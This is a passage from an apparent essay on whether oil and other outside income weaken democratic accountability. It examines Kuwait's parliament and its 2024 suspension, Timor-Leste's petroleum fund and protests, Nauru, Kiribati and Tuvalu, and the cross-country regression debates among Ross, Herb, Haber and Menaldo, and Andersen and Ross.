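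- **Oil ownership:** In 1973 members refused to approve an agreement that gave the state 25% of the Kuwait Oil Company, which BP and Gulf Oil owned. The government negotiated again and obtained 60% in 1974, then took over the rest in 1975.
- **The Dow contract:** In December 2008 the government canceled a $17.4 billion petrochemicals venture with the American company Dow Chemical after members attacked the price and threatened to question the prime minister. Kuwait avoided buying into the industry just as its profits collapsed, but it later had to pay Dow about $2.2 billion in damages.
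- **Borrowing:** The law that let the government borrow expired in 2017, and the assembly would not pass a new one. By 2020 the state was short of cash despite its huge savings abroad, because it also needed a law to withdraw money from its main savings fund.

The borrowing dispute looks like the bargaining between England's kings and Parliament, with loans in place of taxes. The government needed money, and members wanted it to deal with waste and corruption first. In Kuwait, however, the emir closed the assembly, and in March 2025 he issued a decree that allowed up to 30 billion dinars of debt. The assembly's consent was a legal requirement, but foreign investors were willing to lend without it and bought $11.25 billion of Kuwaiti bonds that autumn. Arab Times' *Kuwait borrowed $25 billion in the last 5 years!* (2026) puts the total over five years at $25 billion, all of which must date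 from after the decree.

### Merchants, the 1938 council and the Iraqi threat

Before oil, Kuwait's rulers depended on money from merchants who traded and financed pearl diving. Taxation weakened these merchants, although the rulers' dependence on them seems to fit tax bargaining theory. The merchants' contributions were voluntary until Mubarak al-Sabah, who ruled from 1896 to 1915, built a customs house. Herb argues that Mubarak could then collect taxes without asking for the merchants' help, which made his autocracy possible.

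Merchants could still leave, and around 1910 several leading pearl merchants sailed to Bahrain with their boats after Mubarak raised their taxes. He gave way to get them back. In Bates and Lien's model, people who can move their wealth have this kind of power.

In 1938 merchants demanded a legislative council. The local British representative and most of the ruling family supported them at first, so the ruler had to agree. The council tried to take control of the oil revenue, which then came from payments for exploration rights because exports did not begin until 1946. The British withdrew their support, and the family helped the ruler close the council in 1939. In return, his relatives received most of the senior government posts.

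Herb finds that the strength of Kuwait's merchants does not adequately explain its parliament, though some scholars trace the parliament to them. In the early twentieth century, steamships called 65 times at Manama in Bahrain, 50 times at Dubai and 34 times at Kuwait, so Kuwait was not an unusually busy port. Merchants in all three places demanded councils in 1938, but only Kuwait ended up with a powerful parliament, more than 20 years after the merchants' defeat.

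Herb himself attributes Kuwait's parliament to the threat from Iraq. Kuwait declared independence on June 19, 1961, and within a week Iraq's prime minister, Abd al-Karim Qasim, claimed the country. The Soviet Union blocked Kuwait from joining the United Nations. Kuwait's enemies described it as little more than a family with an oil field. It needed Britain and Egypt to help protect it. An elected parliament would make Kuwait look more like a nation and show that its people supported the ruling Al-Sabah family. In July the emir, Abdullah Salim, sent a delegation around Arab capitals, and its merchant members spoke for it in Cairo. In August he began preparing elections for a constitutional convention.

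The timing and the delegation's report both support Herb. In the report, the delegation argued that letting Kuwaitis take part in government would deprive the country's critics of a weapon. But the merchants influenced how strong the assembly became. Four of the constitution's five drafters came from merchant families. The fifth, the emir's son Saad, wanted to require a two-thirds vote to remove a minister, which would have raised the number needed from 26 to 34 in a house of 50. A committee member appealed to the emir, who sided against his son. In January 2006 the assembly used another of its powers to remove Saad, who had become emir but was too ill to rule.

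An outside threat does not always lead to a parliament. Herb notes that fear of Iran has made Bahrain's Sunni rulers less willing to share power with the country's Shia majority. In Kuwait, the threat came when citizens were already asking for a say and the emir was unusually open to giving them one.

### The United Arab Emirates had the oil but no such parliament

*The Wages of Oil* (Herb 2015) compares Kuwait with the United Arab Emirates (UAE), a federation of seven monarchies. Both countries have very high oil revenue per citizen, provide state jobs for citizens and rely on foreigners for private-sector work. But the UAE has only an advisory council, and its rulers decide who may vote for the elected members. Oil wealth therefore cannot by itself explain why Kuwait had a strong parliament, or why the UAE did not.

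Herb compares Kuwait with the UAE to examine how citizens on state salaries vote. A new hotel or factory offers them little, because it pays almost no tax and mostly employs foreigners. They gain much more from higher public pay, more state jobs and subsidies. Kuwait's assembly therefore had little reason to help private business. In the UAE, ruling families and large investors made policy to suit themselves, admitting huge numbers of foreign workers and promoting real estate. The UAE diversified its economy much more than Kuwait did, but foreigners came to make up 88% of its population.

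As a result, according to Herb, many merchants whose ancestors had demanded a parliament turned against Kuwait's assembly, which a middle class of state employees now dominated. This fits poorly with the argument about independent livelihoods, because the assembly's main supporters had become people who relied on the government for their pay.

Herb's account explains why Kuwaiti voters resisted economic reform, but they cared about more than their salaries. People who live on oil money also lose when officials steal it or sell oil rights too cheaply, and the disputes over oil ownership and the Dow contract fit that concern. Norwegian voters likewise judged their politicians by what the oil fund could have bought.

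Kuwait's system encouraged members of parliament to block policies but gave them little reason to find better ones. They did not form the government, so they could promise higher pay without balancing the budget and defeat a minister's plan without offering another. Herb reports that many people in the Gulf, including Kuwaitis, blamed the assembly for waste and paralysis.

### Why the earlier closures ended

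The ruling family closed the assembly in 1976 and allowed new elections in 1981. It hoped the new members would change the constitution to reduce their own powers, and the government had redrawn the electoral districts to make this more likely, but the members refused. Iran's revolution in 1979 and Iraq's invasion of Iran in 1980 had also given the family reason to seek support at home, though it is hard to say how much this mattered.

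In 1985 the opposition won its first majority in the assembly. It forced out a minister from the ruling family and began questioning others, and in July 1986 the emir closed the assembly again. The price of oil had just collapsed, but he did not need the assembly's help to raise money. In 1989 and 1990 former members led a campaign of petitions and weekly gatherings to demand the assembly's return. Police broke up some of the gatherings, and the emir offered a National Council with few powers instead. Voters elected it in 1990, shortly before Iraq invaded.

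The invasion gave Kuwaitis leverage that the petitions had not. The ruling family fled to Saudi Arabia, where opposition leaders met them in Jeddah that October and promised their support if the family restored the 1962 constitution. The United States was preparing to fight for Kuwait and wanted to show that the monarchy it was defending had popular support. Kuwait held elections in October 1992.

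Money was not the deciding factor, because the government in exile could live on its foreign investments even though Iraq controlled the oil fields. But it needed its citizens' public support for its claim to rule, which they could refuse. If Iraq had not invaded, the ruling family might have kept the weaker council, as Herb suspects it intended to.

After 1992 the assembly lasted more than 30 years, even though the Iraqi threat faded after the United States overthrew Saddam Hussein in 2003. Herb suggests the assembly had gained supporters of its own by then. A class of politicians owed their careers to elections, and many Kuwaitis were proud of having more political freedom than their neighbors.

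### The closure that began in May 2024

Kuwaitis elected an assembly in April 2024, for the fourth time in four years. The Atlas News (2024) reports that the opposition won 29 seats. On May 10, before the new assembly had met, Emir Mishal al-Ahmad al-Sabah dissolved it and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. According to Arab Center Washington DC's *The Supremacy of Executive Power in Kuwait*, the suspension covered seven articles.

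ARY News' *Kuwait emir dissolves parliament in new political crisis* (2024) reports that the emir accused some members of interfering in his powers and others of setting conditions for joining a government. He and the cabinet took over the assembly's powers. International IDEA's *Kuwait's Emir dissolves parliament and suspends part of the Constitution* (2024) explains that the emir's decrees no longer needed the legislature's review and that Kuwait had no clear procedure for bringing the assembly back.

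The courts have not restrained him since. In June 2026 a Constitutional Court panel left in place the law that suspended the assembly's internal rules, according to Al-Jarida's *«الدستورية» تحصن قانون تعليق العمل باللائحة الداخلية لمجلس الأمة* (2026) ("Constitutional Court shields the law suspending the National Assembly's internal rules"). That September Kuwait's highest appeal court sentenced several former members to prison. The Gulf Centre for Human Rights (2026), an advocacy group, reports that Musallam al-Barrak, who was abroad, received three years for spreading false news. He had regularly won more votes than any other Kuwaiti politician. The court also convicted 15 people whom a lower court had acquitted, most of them former members, but did not punish them. Some of these cases began with posts criticizing a rule requiring everyone to give fingerprints and face scans.

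The government has also barred naturalized citizens from voting or standing for parliament, under a decree reported in Arab Times' *Naturalized Kuwaitis lose vote or poll run* (2026). The same changes gave the government more grounds for revoking citizenship, according to The National's *Kuwait approves citizenship law amendments stripping naturalised citizens of political rights* (2026). The new voting rule suggests the government still expects to hold elections of some kind, but it had announced no date by late 2026.

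New Lines Magazine's *Speculation Is Rife About the Future of Kuwait's Parliament* cites the assembly's past recoveries as grounds for hope. But the assembly has stayed closed this time, even though Iran attacked Kuwait during the war of 2026. This counts against any simple version of Herb's argument, though the threat was different. Iran did not claim Kuwait as its own territory, and the emir did not have to win back his country from exile, so he had less need to prove that Kuwaitis wanted his family to rule.

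### What could citizens withhold?

Kuwait's citizens could not withhold enough tax to put pressure on the state. If everyone who paid its non-oil revenue had refused in 2025/26, the state would have lost 2.9 billion dinars. That year it ran a deficit almost two and a half times that size and still paid its employees.

Kuwaitis could refuse to work, but only some of them could do much damage. In April 2016 thousands of oil workers went on strike over planned changes to their pay, and production fell from nearly 3 million barrels a day to about 1.1 million. They returned after three days without winning their demands. Oil workers have never gone on strike to get parliament reopened, and a longer strike would soon threaten the money that pays every public employee, including the strikers.

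The government controls most citizens' salaries, as well as housing loans and citizenship, and can withhold any of these. Since 2024 it has revoked the citizenship of tens of thousands of people, many of them women who gained it by marriage. Someone who might have joined a protest in 1989 now has to consider whether their family could lose their citizenship and all the benefits that come with it.

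Kuwaitis elected opposition members for decades, even while living on state salaries. Like Botswana's public employees, they could oppose the government at little personal risk because ballots were secret. But this protection ended when the emir stopped holding elections, leaving Kuwaitis few safe ways to resist.

The state's finances could eventually give Kuwaitis more leverage. The IMF wants Kuwait to improve its budget balance by about 1% of GDP every year for a decade, through new taxes, slower public hiring and lower energy subsidies. The assembly had long obstructed such measures. If the emir introduces them by decree, Kuwaitis will pay more and receive less without having elected anyone to approve the changes. Ross's findings suggest that people are most likely to demand a say under these conditions. The assembly's suspension reaches its four-year limit in May 2028.

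## Timor-Leste and the Pacific states that live on outside income

Timor-Leste, Nauru, Kiribati and Tuvalu are the strongest candidates for a precedent of democracies staying accountable without relying on taxed work. All four have lived mostly on money from outside, yet their voters have removed several governments, whereas Kuwait's voters could never replace their ruling family.

### Timor-Leste's petroleum money and its taxes

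Timor-Leste, a Southeast Asian country of 1.4 million people, became independent in May 2002 after 24 years of Indonesian occupation and a period of United Nations rule. Its main oil and gas field, Bayu-Undan, began production in 2004, so elections and petroleum money arrived at almost the same time. In 2005 parliament created the Petroleum Fund, which receives the state's petroleum income and invests it abroad.

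From 2005 to 2014, petroleum made up roughly two thirds to four fifths of Timor-Leste's GDP and about nine tenths or more of state revenue. Its share of GDP fell to around half in 2015 and recovered for a time when prices rose in 2021. It is now close to zero because the Bayu-Undan field shut down in June 2025. The state still lives on petroleum money saved in a fund. In most years since 2008, withdrawals from that fund have covered between two thirds and nine tenths of government spending.

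The table uses the Government of Timor-Leste's *General State Budget 2026*. The figure for spending in 2024 comes from Prime Minister Xanana Gusmão's *Presentation of the Draft Law on the General State Budget for 2026* (2025).

| US$ million | 2024 | 2025 budget | 2026 budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | 1,930 | 2,177 | 2,291 |
| Withdrawn from the fund | 1,300 | 1,561 | 1,719 |
| Taxes, fees and other domestic revenue | 234 | 259 | 259 |
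| Tax on wages (included above) | 24 | 24 | 25 |
| Fund money, % of spending | 67 | 72 | 75 |
| Domestic revenue, % of spending | 12 | 12 | 11 |

Most of the remaining money in the two budgets was cash left over from earlier years. Excluding leftover cash and loans, the fund supplies about 85% of the state's revenue in 2026.

Timor-Leste's tax on wages pays for about 1% of spending. Residents owe 10% of what they earn above $500 a month, and most people earn too little to pay anything. Many of the people who pay the tax work for the state, which has a wage bill of $487 million. APSN (2025), a regional news network, cites World Bank figures showing that domestic revenue has stayed below 12% of GDP, while spending averaged around 85% of GDP from 2013 to 2023.

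The government has also cut taxes while using the fund to pay its bills. After taking office in 2023, it lowered import duty from 5% to 2.5% and abolished a tax on sugar. It planned to introduce a value-added tax worth about 1% of GDP in 2027, but Gusmão told parliament that the tax would wait until the tax offices and the population were ready.

### Rejected budgets and changes of government

Fretilin, which had led the resistance to Indonesia, governed first. It lost its majority in 2007, and Gusmão formed a coalition without it. In 2017 Fretilin narrowly came first and formed a minority government, but parliament rejected its program. An early election in 2018 brought in a coalition of Gusmão's CNRT and two other parties. Voters removed that coalition's successor in 2023, and Gusmão became prime minister again. Each outgoing government left office peacefully.

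The Court of Appeal and two presidents have also challenged government spending. In 2008 the court ruled against a plan to withdraw more from the Petroleum Fund than the sustainable amount set by law, because the government had not properly justified it. President Taur Matan Ruak vetoed the 2016 budget because he thought it neglected health, education and farming, but parliament passed it again unanimously. His successor, Francisco "Lú-Olo" Guterres, vetoed the 2019 budget, which included $650 million to buy stakes in Greater Sunrise, an undeveloped gas field. The government took the purchase out of the budget and had the fund lend the money to the national oil company instead.

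Lú-Olo also refused to appoint several CNRT ministers, citing corruption investigations and doubts about their conduct. The CNRT retaliated in January 2020 by withholding its votes from its own coalition's budget, which failed. The state ran on monthly installments based on the previous year's budget, and the Government of Timor-Leste lists the delay among the causes of an 8.5% fall in non-oil GDP in 2020. Parliament could block a budget, but the members who did so were fighting over ministries and showed little concern for waste.

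The courts have had less protection. They convicted a former justice minister of corruption in 2012 and a former finance minister in 2016. But in 2014 the government dismissed all the foreign judges and prosecutors and ordered several to leave within 48 hours. It blamed them for losing tax cases against oil companies. Critics noted that some of those dismissed were handling cases against ministers.

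Timor-Leste passes the test for a precedent. Its government has drawn almost all its income from rent for nearly 20 years, if withdrawals from its petroleum fund are counted as rent. In that time, incumbents have lost elections and left office, and parliament has rejected a budget.

### The protests over cars and pensions

The best evidence on how Timorese react to the misuse of petroleum money comes from September 2025. Parliament planned to spend $4.2 million on new SUVs for its 65 members, or about $65,000 each. International IDEA's *Parliament drops two spending plans amid public pressure* (2025) describes three days of student-led protests in the capital, Dili, from September 15. More than 2,000 people took part in the protests, the largest organized since independence.

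Parliament canceled the cars on the second day. The protesters then went further and demanded an end to the lifetime pensions that a 2006 law gave former members and officials. Parliament agreed within two weeks. According to Tatoli's *Ramos-Horta Promulgates Law Ending Lifetime Pensions for Ex-MPs and Leaders* (2025), the vote was unanimous and the repeal was retroactive to May 2002, so even leaders of the independence struggle lost their pensions.

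Presumably, few of the students had paid income tax. The Jakarta Post's *Timor Leste scraps lifetime pensions after protests* (2025) quotes one who wanted the money spent on farming, health and education. This resembles the dissatisfaction Listhaug found in Norway, and is hard to reconcile with the idea that people guard public money only when it comes from their own taxes.

Politicians had reasons to give in that had little to do with revenue. Many had promised in the 2023 campaign to end the pensions, and the $4.2 million purchase was less than 0.2% of the budget. The protests therefore show that Timorese can stop a visible privilege, which is easier than controlling how the government spends the rest of its budget.

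### Less scrutiny in 2026

Parliament has been much gentler with the budget as a whole. La’o Hamutuk's *2026 General State Budget* (2025), a page by a Dili research group that follows public spending, records that members proposed 89 amendments in November 2025, two months after the protests, and voted down nearly all of them. The 23 opposition members abstained from the final vote, and nobody voted against the budget. President José Ramos-Horta signed it two days after receiving it.

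In June 2026 parliament added $101 million to the budget, mostly to protect the country from high fuel prices. The vote was 42 to 0, again with 23 abstentions (Tatoli, *President Ramos-Horta promulgates 2026 amended state budget*, 2026). Gusmão financed the increase without withdrawing more from the fund.

A change in October 2026 could do more lasting harm. Parliament raised the value above which contracts need the state audit court's approval before the government can go ahead, from $5 million to $25 million. RTP's *Oposição timorense alerta para risco de corrupção após limitação de fiscalização* (2026) ("Timorese opposition warns of corruption risk after limits on oversight") reports that the government said the volume of cases had delayed important projects and that auditors would now have time for deeper checks. The opposition expects more corruption. The SUV purchase cost less than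 $5 million, so it would not have needed approval under either rule, but roads and public buildings often cost between $5 million and $25 million.

The government proposed a 2027 budget of $2.57 billion, 22% more than the ceiling it had set in July. According to La'o Hamutuk's *2027 General State Budget* (2026), no parliamentary committee scheduled a hearing with civic groups, though La'o Hamutuk presented its criticisms at a parliamentary workshop. La'o Hamutuk also notes that Parliament approved the proposal in general on November 11, with detailed debate due to start two weeks later.

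Timor-Leste's strongest checks on spending came when the president and the government were rivals. Ramos-Horta won the presidency in 2022 with Gusmão's support, and the two have had little reason to obstruct each other since Gusmão's return. Accountability there appears to depend more on competition among politicians than on steady pressure from voters.

### The limits of Timor-Leste as a precedent

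Most Timorese do not live on government salaries. Roughly two thirds of households grow crops or keep animals, and many other people trade informally. A farmer who works her own land can vote for the opposition at little risk because the government can't dismiss her. Timor-Leste is therefore a precedent for accountability without much taxation, but it doesn't show that accountability can survive where people have no independent livelihood. Kuwait comes closer to that situation, and accountability has not survived there.

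This independence is also modest. Non-oil exports, mainly coffee, earn $21 million a year, while imports cost $923 million, and petroleum money pays for most of them. The 2026 budget includes $355 million in veterans' and social security benefits. Payments like these began partly to keep the peace. In 2006 fighting between soldiers and police killed dozens of people and drove about 150,000 from their homes. Gusmão's first government paid the displaced families to rebuild and the dismissed soldiers to go home. This fits Mahdavy's account of states buying off discontent, but here the payments probably helped elections survive.

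Foreigners helped build and protect the state. The United Nations governed the territory from 1999 and organized its first elections, and Australian-led troops returned in 2006 to restore order. Foreign troops and UN police stayed until about the end of 2012, so the changes of government in 2017, 2018 and 2023 are better evidence of what Timorese institutions can do alone. Donor projects still equaled nearly 10% of non-oil GDP in 2024, according to the IMF's *Democratic Republic of Timor-Leste 2025 Article IV Consultation* (2025).

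Power has also moved among very few people. Only Gusmão, Ramos-Horta, Ruak and Lú-Olo have been elected president since 2001, and all four helped lead the struggle against Indonesia. Their standing with voters does not come from handing out petroleum money, which may make them readier to accept defeat than politicians who have nothing else to offer. Gusmão turned 80 in June 2026 and Lú-Olo died the same month, and their successors may behave differently.

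The arrangement cannot last without new income. The law treats 3% of petroleum wealth as a sustainable withdrawal, or $543 million in 2026. Gusmão asked parliament to approve more than three times that amount, while telling it that the fund was "not our piggy bank". His government projects that the fund could be empty by 2037, and the IMF (2026) expects it to run out in the late 2030s if policy does not change. Executive Digest's *Timor-Leste continua a gastar "muito mais" do que as suas receitas* (2026) ("Timor-Leste continues to spend 'much more' than its revenue") reports that the 2027 budget's financing needs exceed 60% of non-oil GDP. Developing Greater Sunrise might postpone the problem. Otherwise the government will have to make deep cuts and raise taxes. Ross's findings suggest that this would make citizens more demanding.

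### Nauru on phosphate and Australian payments

The three Pacific states are far smaller. The table gives rough figures for the early 2020s, except for Timor-Leste's revenue share, which is for 2026. Outside income includes grants.

| State | Residents | Residents per member of parliament | Fishing licences, % of revenue before grants | All outside income, % of revenue | Freedom House score, out of 100 |
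|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timor-Leste | 1,400,000 | 21,000 | – | 85 | about 72 |
| Kiribati | 130,000 | 3,000 | about 70 | about 80 | about 90 |
| Nauru | 12,000 | 600 | about 25 | 75 or more | about 77 |
| Tuvalu | 11,000 | 700 | about 50 | about 80 | about 93 |

Nauru, an island of 21 square kilometers, became independent in 1968 and soon took over its phosphate mines. Phosphate, used in fertilizer, paid for almost everything the state did. For a time Nauruans were among the richest people in the world, and they paid no income tax.

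Nauru's parliament chooses the president from among its members and can remove the president at any time. Hammer DeRoburt, who led the country to independence, lost the presidency after the 1976 election. He returned in 1978, when a successor resigned because parliament had rejected a spending bill. Members removed him for the last time in 1989. By one count, Nauru had 17 changes of administration between 1989 and 2003.

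Nauru's frequent changes of president did not protect its money. The country had put more than A$1 billion of phosphate income into a trust, but governments lost most of it through bad investments, borrowing and theft. They bought hotels and office towers and kept an oversized airline. In 1993 Nauru financed a London musical about Leonardo da Vinci that closed within weeks. Members of parliament could easily remove a president, but the next one had the same access to the trust, and the accounts were no better.

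Nauru's new source of income was Australia, which paid it to hold asylum seekers from 2001 to 2008 and again from 2012. Fees, visa charges and taxes connected with the camps came to supply roughly half of government revenue or more. In 2014 Nauru introduced a 10% income tax, but it fell mainly on foreign workers and high earners, so it too depended heavily on the camps.

That same year President Baron Waqa's government attacked the institutions that could restrain it. In January it deported the country's only magistrate, an Australian named Peter Law, ignoring Chief Justice Geoffrey Eames's order to stop. It then canceled Eames's visa, so he couldn't return to Nauru, and he resigned in March. In May and June parliament suspended five of its 19 members, three of them for criticizing the government in foreign media. The visa fee for journalists rose from A$200 to A$8,000.

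Voters removed Waqa from parliament in 2019, and he left office. But David Adeang, his justice minister in 2014, became president in 2023. The courts also remained weaker because Nauru had ended appeals to Australia's High Court in 2018 while opponents of the government were on trial over a protest.

Nauru formally passes the test for the phosphate years, when it lived almost wholly on rent, leaders who lost power left office, and parliament blocked spending. But its record shows a weakness in the test, because a parliament can reject a budget while nobody protects the savings. Nauru has failed the test since 2012, because the government removed judges and opposition members who obstructed it.

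### Kiribati and Tuvalu on fishing licences

Kiribati and Tuvalu control huge areas of ocean rich in tuna, where most of the fishing ships are foreign. With Nauru and five other countries, they limit the number of days ships may fish and sell those days for at least $8,000 each. Kiribati's licence income rose from about A$30 million in 2011 to nearly A$200 million in 2015, with almost no extra work by its people. The income varies from year to year because the tuna move with the weather.

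In Kiribati, parliament nominates the presidential candidates and voters choose among them. In 2003 parliament removed President Teburoro Tito after criticism of his government's costly aircraft lease. In 2016, at the height of the fishing boom, the opposition candidate, Taneti Maamau, defeated the governing party's candidate and took office peacefully.

In 2022 Maamau's government suspended a High Court judge, David Lambourne, who was married to the leader of the opposition, and then the chief justice. When the three judges of the appeal court ruled that the government couldn't deport Lambourne, it suspended them as well, leaving the country without a functioning senior court. Kiribati had been one of the highest-rated democracies in the Pacific, and the suspensions came without any change in how it raised money.

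Kiribati narrowly fails the test. It has probably drawn more than three quarters of its revenue from outside since about 2013, and incumbents lost in 2016. But parliament's best-known action over spending came ten years before the boom, and the courts could not restrain the government in 2022.

Besides its income from fishing and grants, Tuvalu earns several million dollars a year by leasing its internet suffix, .tv, and draws income from a trust fund that Australia, New Zealand and Britain helped set up in 1987. The country has no political parties, and prime ministers depend on a majority of the 16 or so members of parliament, most of whom know one another well.

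In December 2010 Tuvalu's parliament removed Maatia Toafa after three months as prime minister, apparently in part because his budget threatened to reduce payments for patients treated abroad. In 2013 another prime minister, Willy Telavi, avoided calling parliament after losing his majority, and the governor-general dismissed him. Prime ministers also lost power after the 2019 and 2024 elections, in the second case because the prime minister lost his own seat. Tuvalu passes the test, though the evidence about spending rests heavily on a single vote of no confidence, in 2010.

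### Does something else do the work of taxation?

Small size is the most obvious alternative explanation. A Tuvaluan who wants a new clinic can ask a member of parliament who represents about 700 people and may be a relative. A government with a majority of two falls if two members change sides, so ministers have to keep people content even when the government does not need their taxes.

The same closeness helps governments punish critics. In *Democracy in Small States* (2018), Jack Corbett and Wouter Veenendaal argue that personal politics helps democracy survive in tiny countries but also brings favoritism and pressure on opponents. Nauru's government crippled the opposition by suspending only five people. Small size alone does not make a country democratic. Brunei has only about 450,000 people and large oil revenues, but its sultan rules without an elected parliament. Timor-Leste, with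 21,000 people for each member of parliament, is too large for personal acquaintance to explain its democratic record.

Customary landholding gives people some independence. Families in Kiribati and Tuvalu inherit land, outsiders generally can't buy it, and many people on the outer islands fish and grow part of their food. A minister cannot evict them for how they vote. But the state supplies much of their cash. Kiribati buys dried coconut from islanders for well above its market value, and in 2016 the government doubled the price it pays to A$2 a kilogram. On Nauru, mining destroyed most of the island's interior and people import nearly all their food, so land offers much less protection. Nauru's landowners did receive phosphate royalties directly, so some of the rent did not go through the government.

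Foreign governments can put pressure on these states by withholding money, which the states' own citizens cannot do. Tuvalu's trust fund has donor representatives on its board, which makes it hard for a prime minister to raid it, whereas Nauru alone controlled its phosphate trust. New Zealand suspended its aid to Nauru's justice system in 2015 because of the treatment of judges and opposition members. Australia, which paid Nauru far more, kept paying because it needed the detention camp there. A government that depends on foreign money has to satisfy those who provide it, and what they want may have little to do with how it treats its own people.

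In a rent-funded state, the freedom to emigrate gives people little of the leverage that Bates and Lien describe. Since 2025 Australia has offered 280 Tuvaluans a year the right to live there, and most of the population entered the first ballot for these places. When emigrants leave, Tuvalu loses teachers and nurses but hardly any revenue, and fewer people share the fishing money.

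## Comparisons across many countries

Kuwait and Timor-Leste both rely on oil revenue and tax their citizens lightly, but Kuwait's emir closed parliament while Timorese voters have repeatedly changed their government. Taxation cannot explain that difference. Many other factors could, but there are more possible explanations than countries to test them on.

A regression across many countries estimates how democracy varies with oil wealth after allowing for other measured differences, such as income. It loses detail because it reduces each country to a few numbers per year, and researchers can allow only for differences that someone has measured.

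### Fuel exports and democracy scores

In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) used data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. He measured dependence on oil as fuel exports divided by GDP. His democracy scores, from 0 to 10, came from Polity, a dataset that rates how countries choose their leaders and what limits those leaders' power. His regression also included mineral exports, income per person, the Muslim share of the population, OECD membership, and each country's democracy score five years earlier.

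For each extra percentage point of GDP that came from fuel exports, a country's democracy score was about 0.035 points lower five years later. For Kuwait or Nigeria in the mid-1990s, where fuel exports were about 45% of GDP, that adds up to 1.5 points. The same dependence on other minerals was associated with a score 2.1 points lower. Exports of food and other farm products did not lower the score, which Ross considers consistent with rentier theory because farming yields little rent and employs many people.

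Ross's own checks raised many of the issues that were later disputed. When he allowed for anything else that set the seven countries of the Arabian Peninsula apart, the estimated effect of oil shrank by about 60%. It was still statistically significant, meaning chance alone would rarely produce a result that large. But the effects of oil and minerals both lost significance when he used fixed effects, which compares each country only with itself in other years.

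### Why dividing by GDP can mislead

The table shows two invented countries, with the poor one before and after its farms fail.

| Country | Oil income per person | Other income per person | Oil, % of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | $3,000 | $27,000 | 10 |
| Poor | $300 | $700 | 30 |
| Poor, after farms fail | $300 | $300 | 50 |

The poor country has a tenth of the rich one's oil income but depends on oil three times as much. If poor countries are less democratic for reasons unrelated to oil, a study that measures dependence on oil may wrongly attribute the difference to oil. *The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross, 2014) therefore uses oil income per person.

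The last row shows how bad government can raise resource dependence. If a dictator ruins the farms, oil's share rises to 50% even though the country sells no more oil than before. Haber and Menaldo (2007) warn in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* that a country's lasting institutions help determine both its resource dependence and its type of government, especially when dependence is measured as a share of GDP.

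This problem bears on the claim that a large non-resource economy protects democracy. Ross calculates the effect of an oil discovery that yields $10 billion a year in a country of 20 million people, or $500 per person. If income was $1,720 per person before the discovery, it rises to $2,220, and oil makes up 22.5% of it. The oil share lowers the democracy score by 0.78 points and the higher income raises it by 0.24, for a net loss of 0.54. A country that started at $800 per person would lose 0.93 points, while one that started at $8,000 would lose 0.16.

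Other income appears to protect democracy in those numbers largely because of the formula. The same $500 is a smaller share of a larger economy, so any harmful effect of the share will look milder in richer countries. Ross did not separately test whether oil did less damage in richer countries. A simple regression on oil income per person instead assumes that $500 has the same effect in Norway as in Chad. Neither approach can show whether the non-resource economy matters.

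### How democratic would oil states be without oil?

Controlling for income is also a problem because it means comparing Kuwait with equally rich countries that have no oil, when Kuwait would be much poorer without its oil. In *No Representation without Taxation?* (2005), Herb measured dependence as the share of government revenue that came from resources. Haber and Menaldo explain that he calculated how much poorer resource-dependent countries would have been without their resources, then estimated how democratic they would have been at that lower income. The net harm to democracy was negligible. Herb also reports, in an abstract reprinted in the blog post *Does the rentier state stifle democracy?*, that a country's democracy score was strongly correlated with democracy in the surrounding region.

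Under Ross's estimates, oil's net effect on a country's score depends on what its income would have been without oil. Suppose a country has an income of $20,000 per person and fuel exports equal to 45% of GDP. The oil share lowers its score by about 1.6 points. If income would have been $11,000 without oil, the extra income raises the score by only about 0.6 points, so oil lowers the score overall. But if the country's shops and builders depend on oil money and income would have been only $2,000, the extra income raises the score by 2.1 points, which more than offsets the loss. The two effects cancel out if income without oil would have been about $3,700.

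Herb's correction assumes that oil income helps democracy as much as other income does. Ross discusses the political scientist Ronald Inglehart's objection that wealth helps democracy mainly through education and specialized work, which make people better at organizing and give them more bargaining power. If oil makes a country rich without those changes, Herb's method overstates how much oil income helps democracy.

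### Following countries over time

Haber and Menaldo objected to judging oil's effects by comparing countries as different as Venezuela and Denmark. They wanted to observe each country before and after it became a major oil producer. They also proposed comparing similar countries, such as Venezuela and Colombia. The two had been one country until 1830, and both were poor and authoritarian when Venezuela found oil in 1917.

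This approach leaves out some of the countries that matter most to rentier theory. The 2007 draft excludes Kuwait and Saudi Arabia because both were major producers before independence, and Oman because its type of government had not changed since independence.

Haber and Menaldo's 2011 article "Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?" used data from 1800 to 2006, and its main regressions covered 163 countries. They measured oil income per person and, for 18 countries, the share of government revenue that came from resources. They also plotted the histories of 53 resource-reliant countries. In eight of these, democracy tended to fall as resource wealth rose, in 19 it tended to rise, and the other 26 showed no clear pattern. Their fixed-effects regressions showed no general harm to democracy from oil, and some showed a small benefit.

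Andersen and Ross reanalyzed the same data and argued that the harm began only when governments gained control of the rents. Foreign companies kept much of the profit until governments nationalized their oil industries or renegotiated contracts, mostly in the 1970s. By one estimate they cite, governments' share of oil profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. A study that starts in 1800 therefore combines about 175 years in which most governments received little oil money with about 30 in which they received a lot.

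From 1940 to 1980, dictatorships with and without significant oil income became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, those without it democratized at more than twice the rate of those earning at least $100 per person from oil. With a threshold of $500 per person, they democratized at five times the rate.

Andersen and Ross also criticized the study of 53 countries for lacking a comparison group. Many oil states became somewhat more democratic after the mid-1970s, but countries without oil changed much more, so looking only at the oil states' histories makes oil seem harmless. The comparisons with neighbors in Haber and Menaldo's draft partly answer this criticism, although oil can affect the neighbors too. Egypt and Jordan, for example, received aid from Gulf oil producers and money from citizens working there.

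The size of the effect depends heavily on when it is assumed to begin. In one of Andersen and Ross's models, with a break in 1980, an extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score by 1 point out of 100 over five years. Moving the break to 1984 raises the loss to 4.7 points. Countries nationalized at different times, so no year is obviously correct, and Andersen and Ross acknowledge they cannot prove nationalization caused the change. They estimate that oil explains about 3% of the variation in scores within oil-producing countries after 1984.

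Missing data could also distort the results, especially if secretive governments publish less. Ross's main regression in 2001 used 2,183 of 3,752 possible yearly observations. In 2017, Lall reanalyzed Haber and Menaldo's data using multiple imputation, which estimates each missing value several times and accounts for the uncertainty. His results supported Andersen and Ross's conclusion that oil became harmful after nationalization.

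This dispute is mainly about whether oil keeps dictators in power, whereas Norway, Botswana and Trinidad and Tobago were already democracies when their large revenues arrived. Andersen and Ross cite several studies to support the view that oil makes dictatorships less likely to become democracies but on average has no effect on existing ones. That would make Norway's record less surprising.

### Measuring government revenue directly

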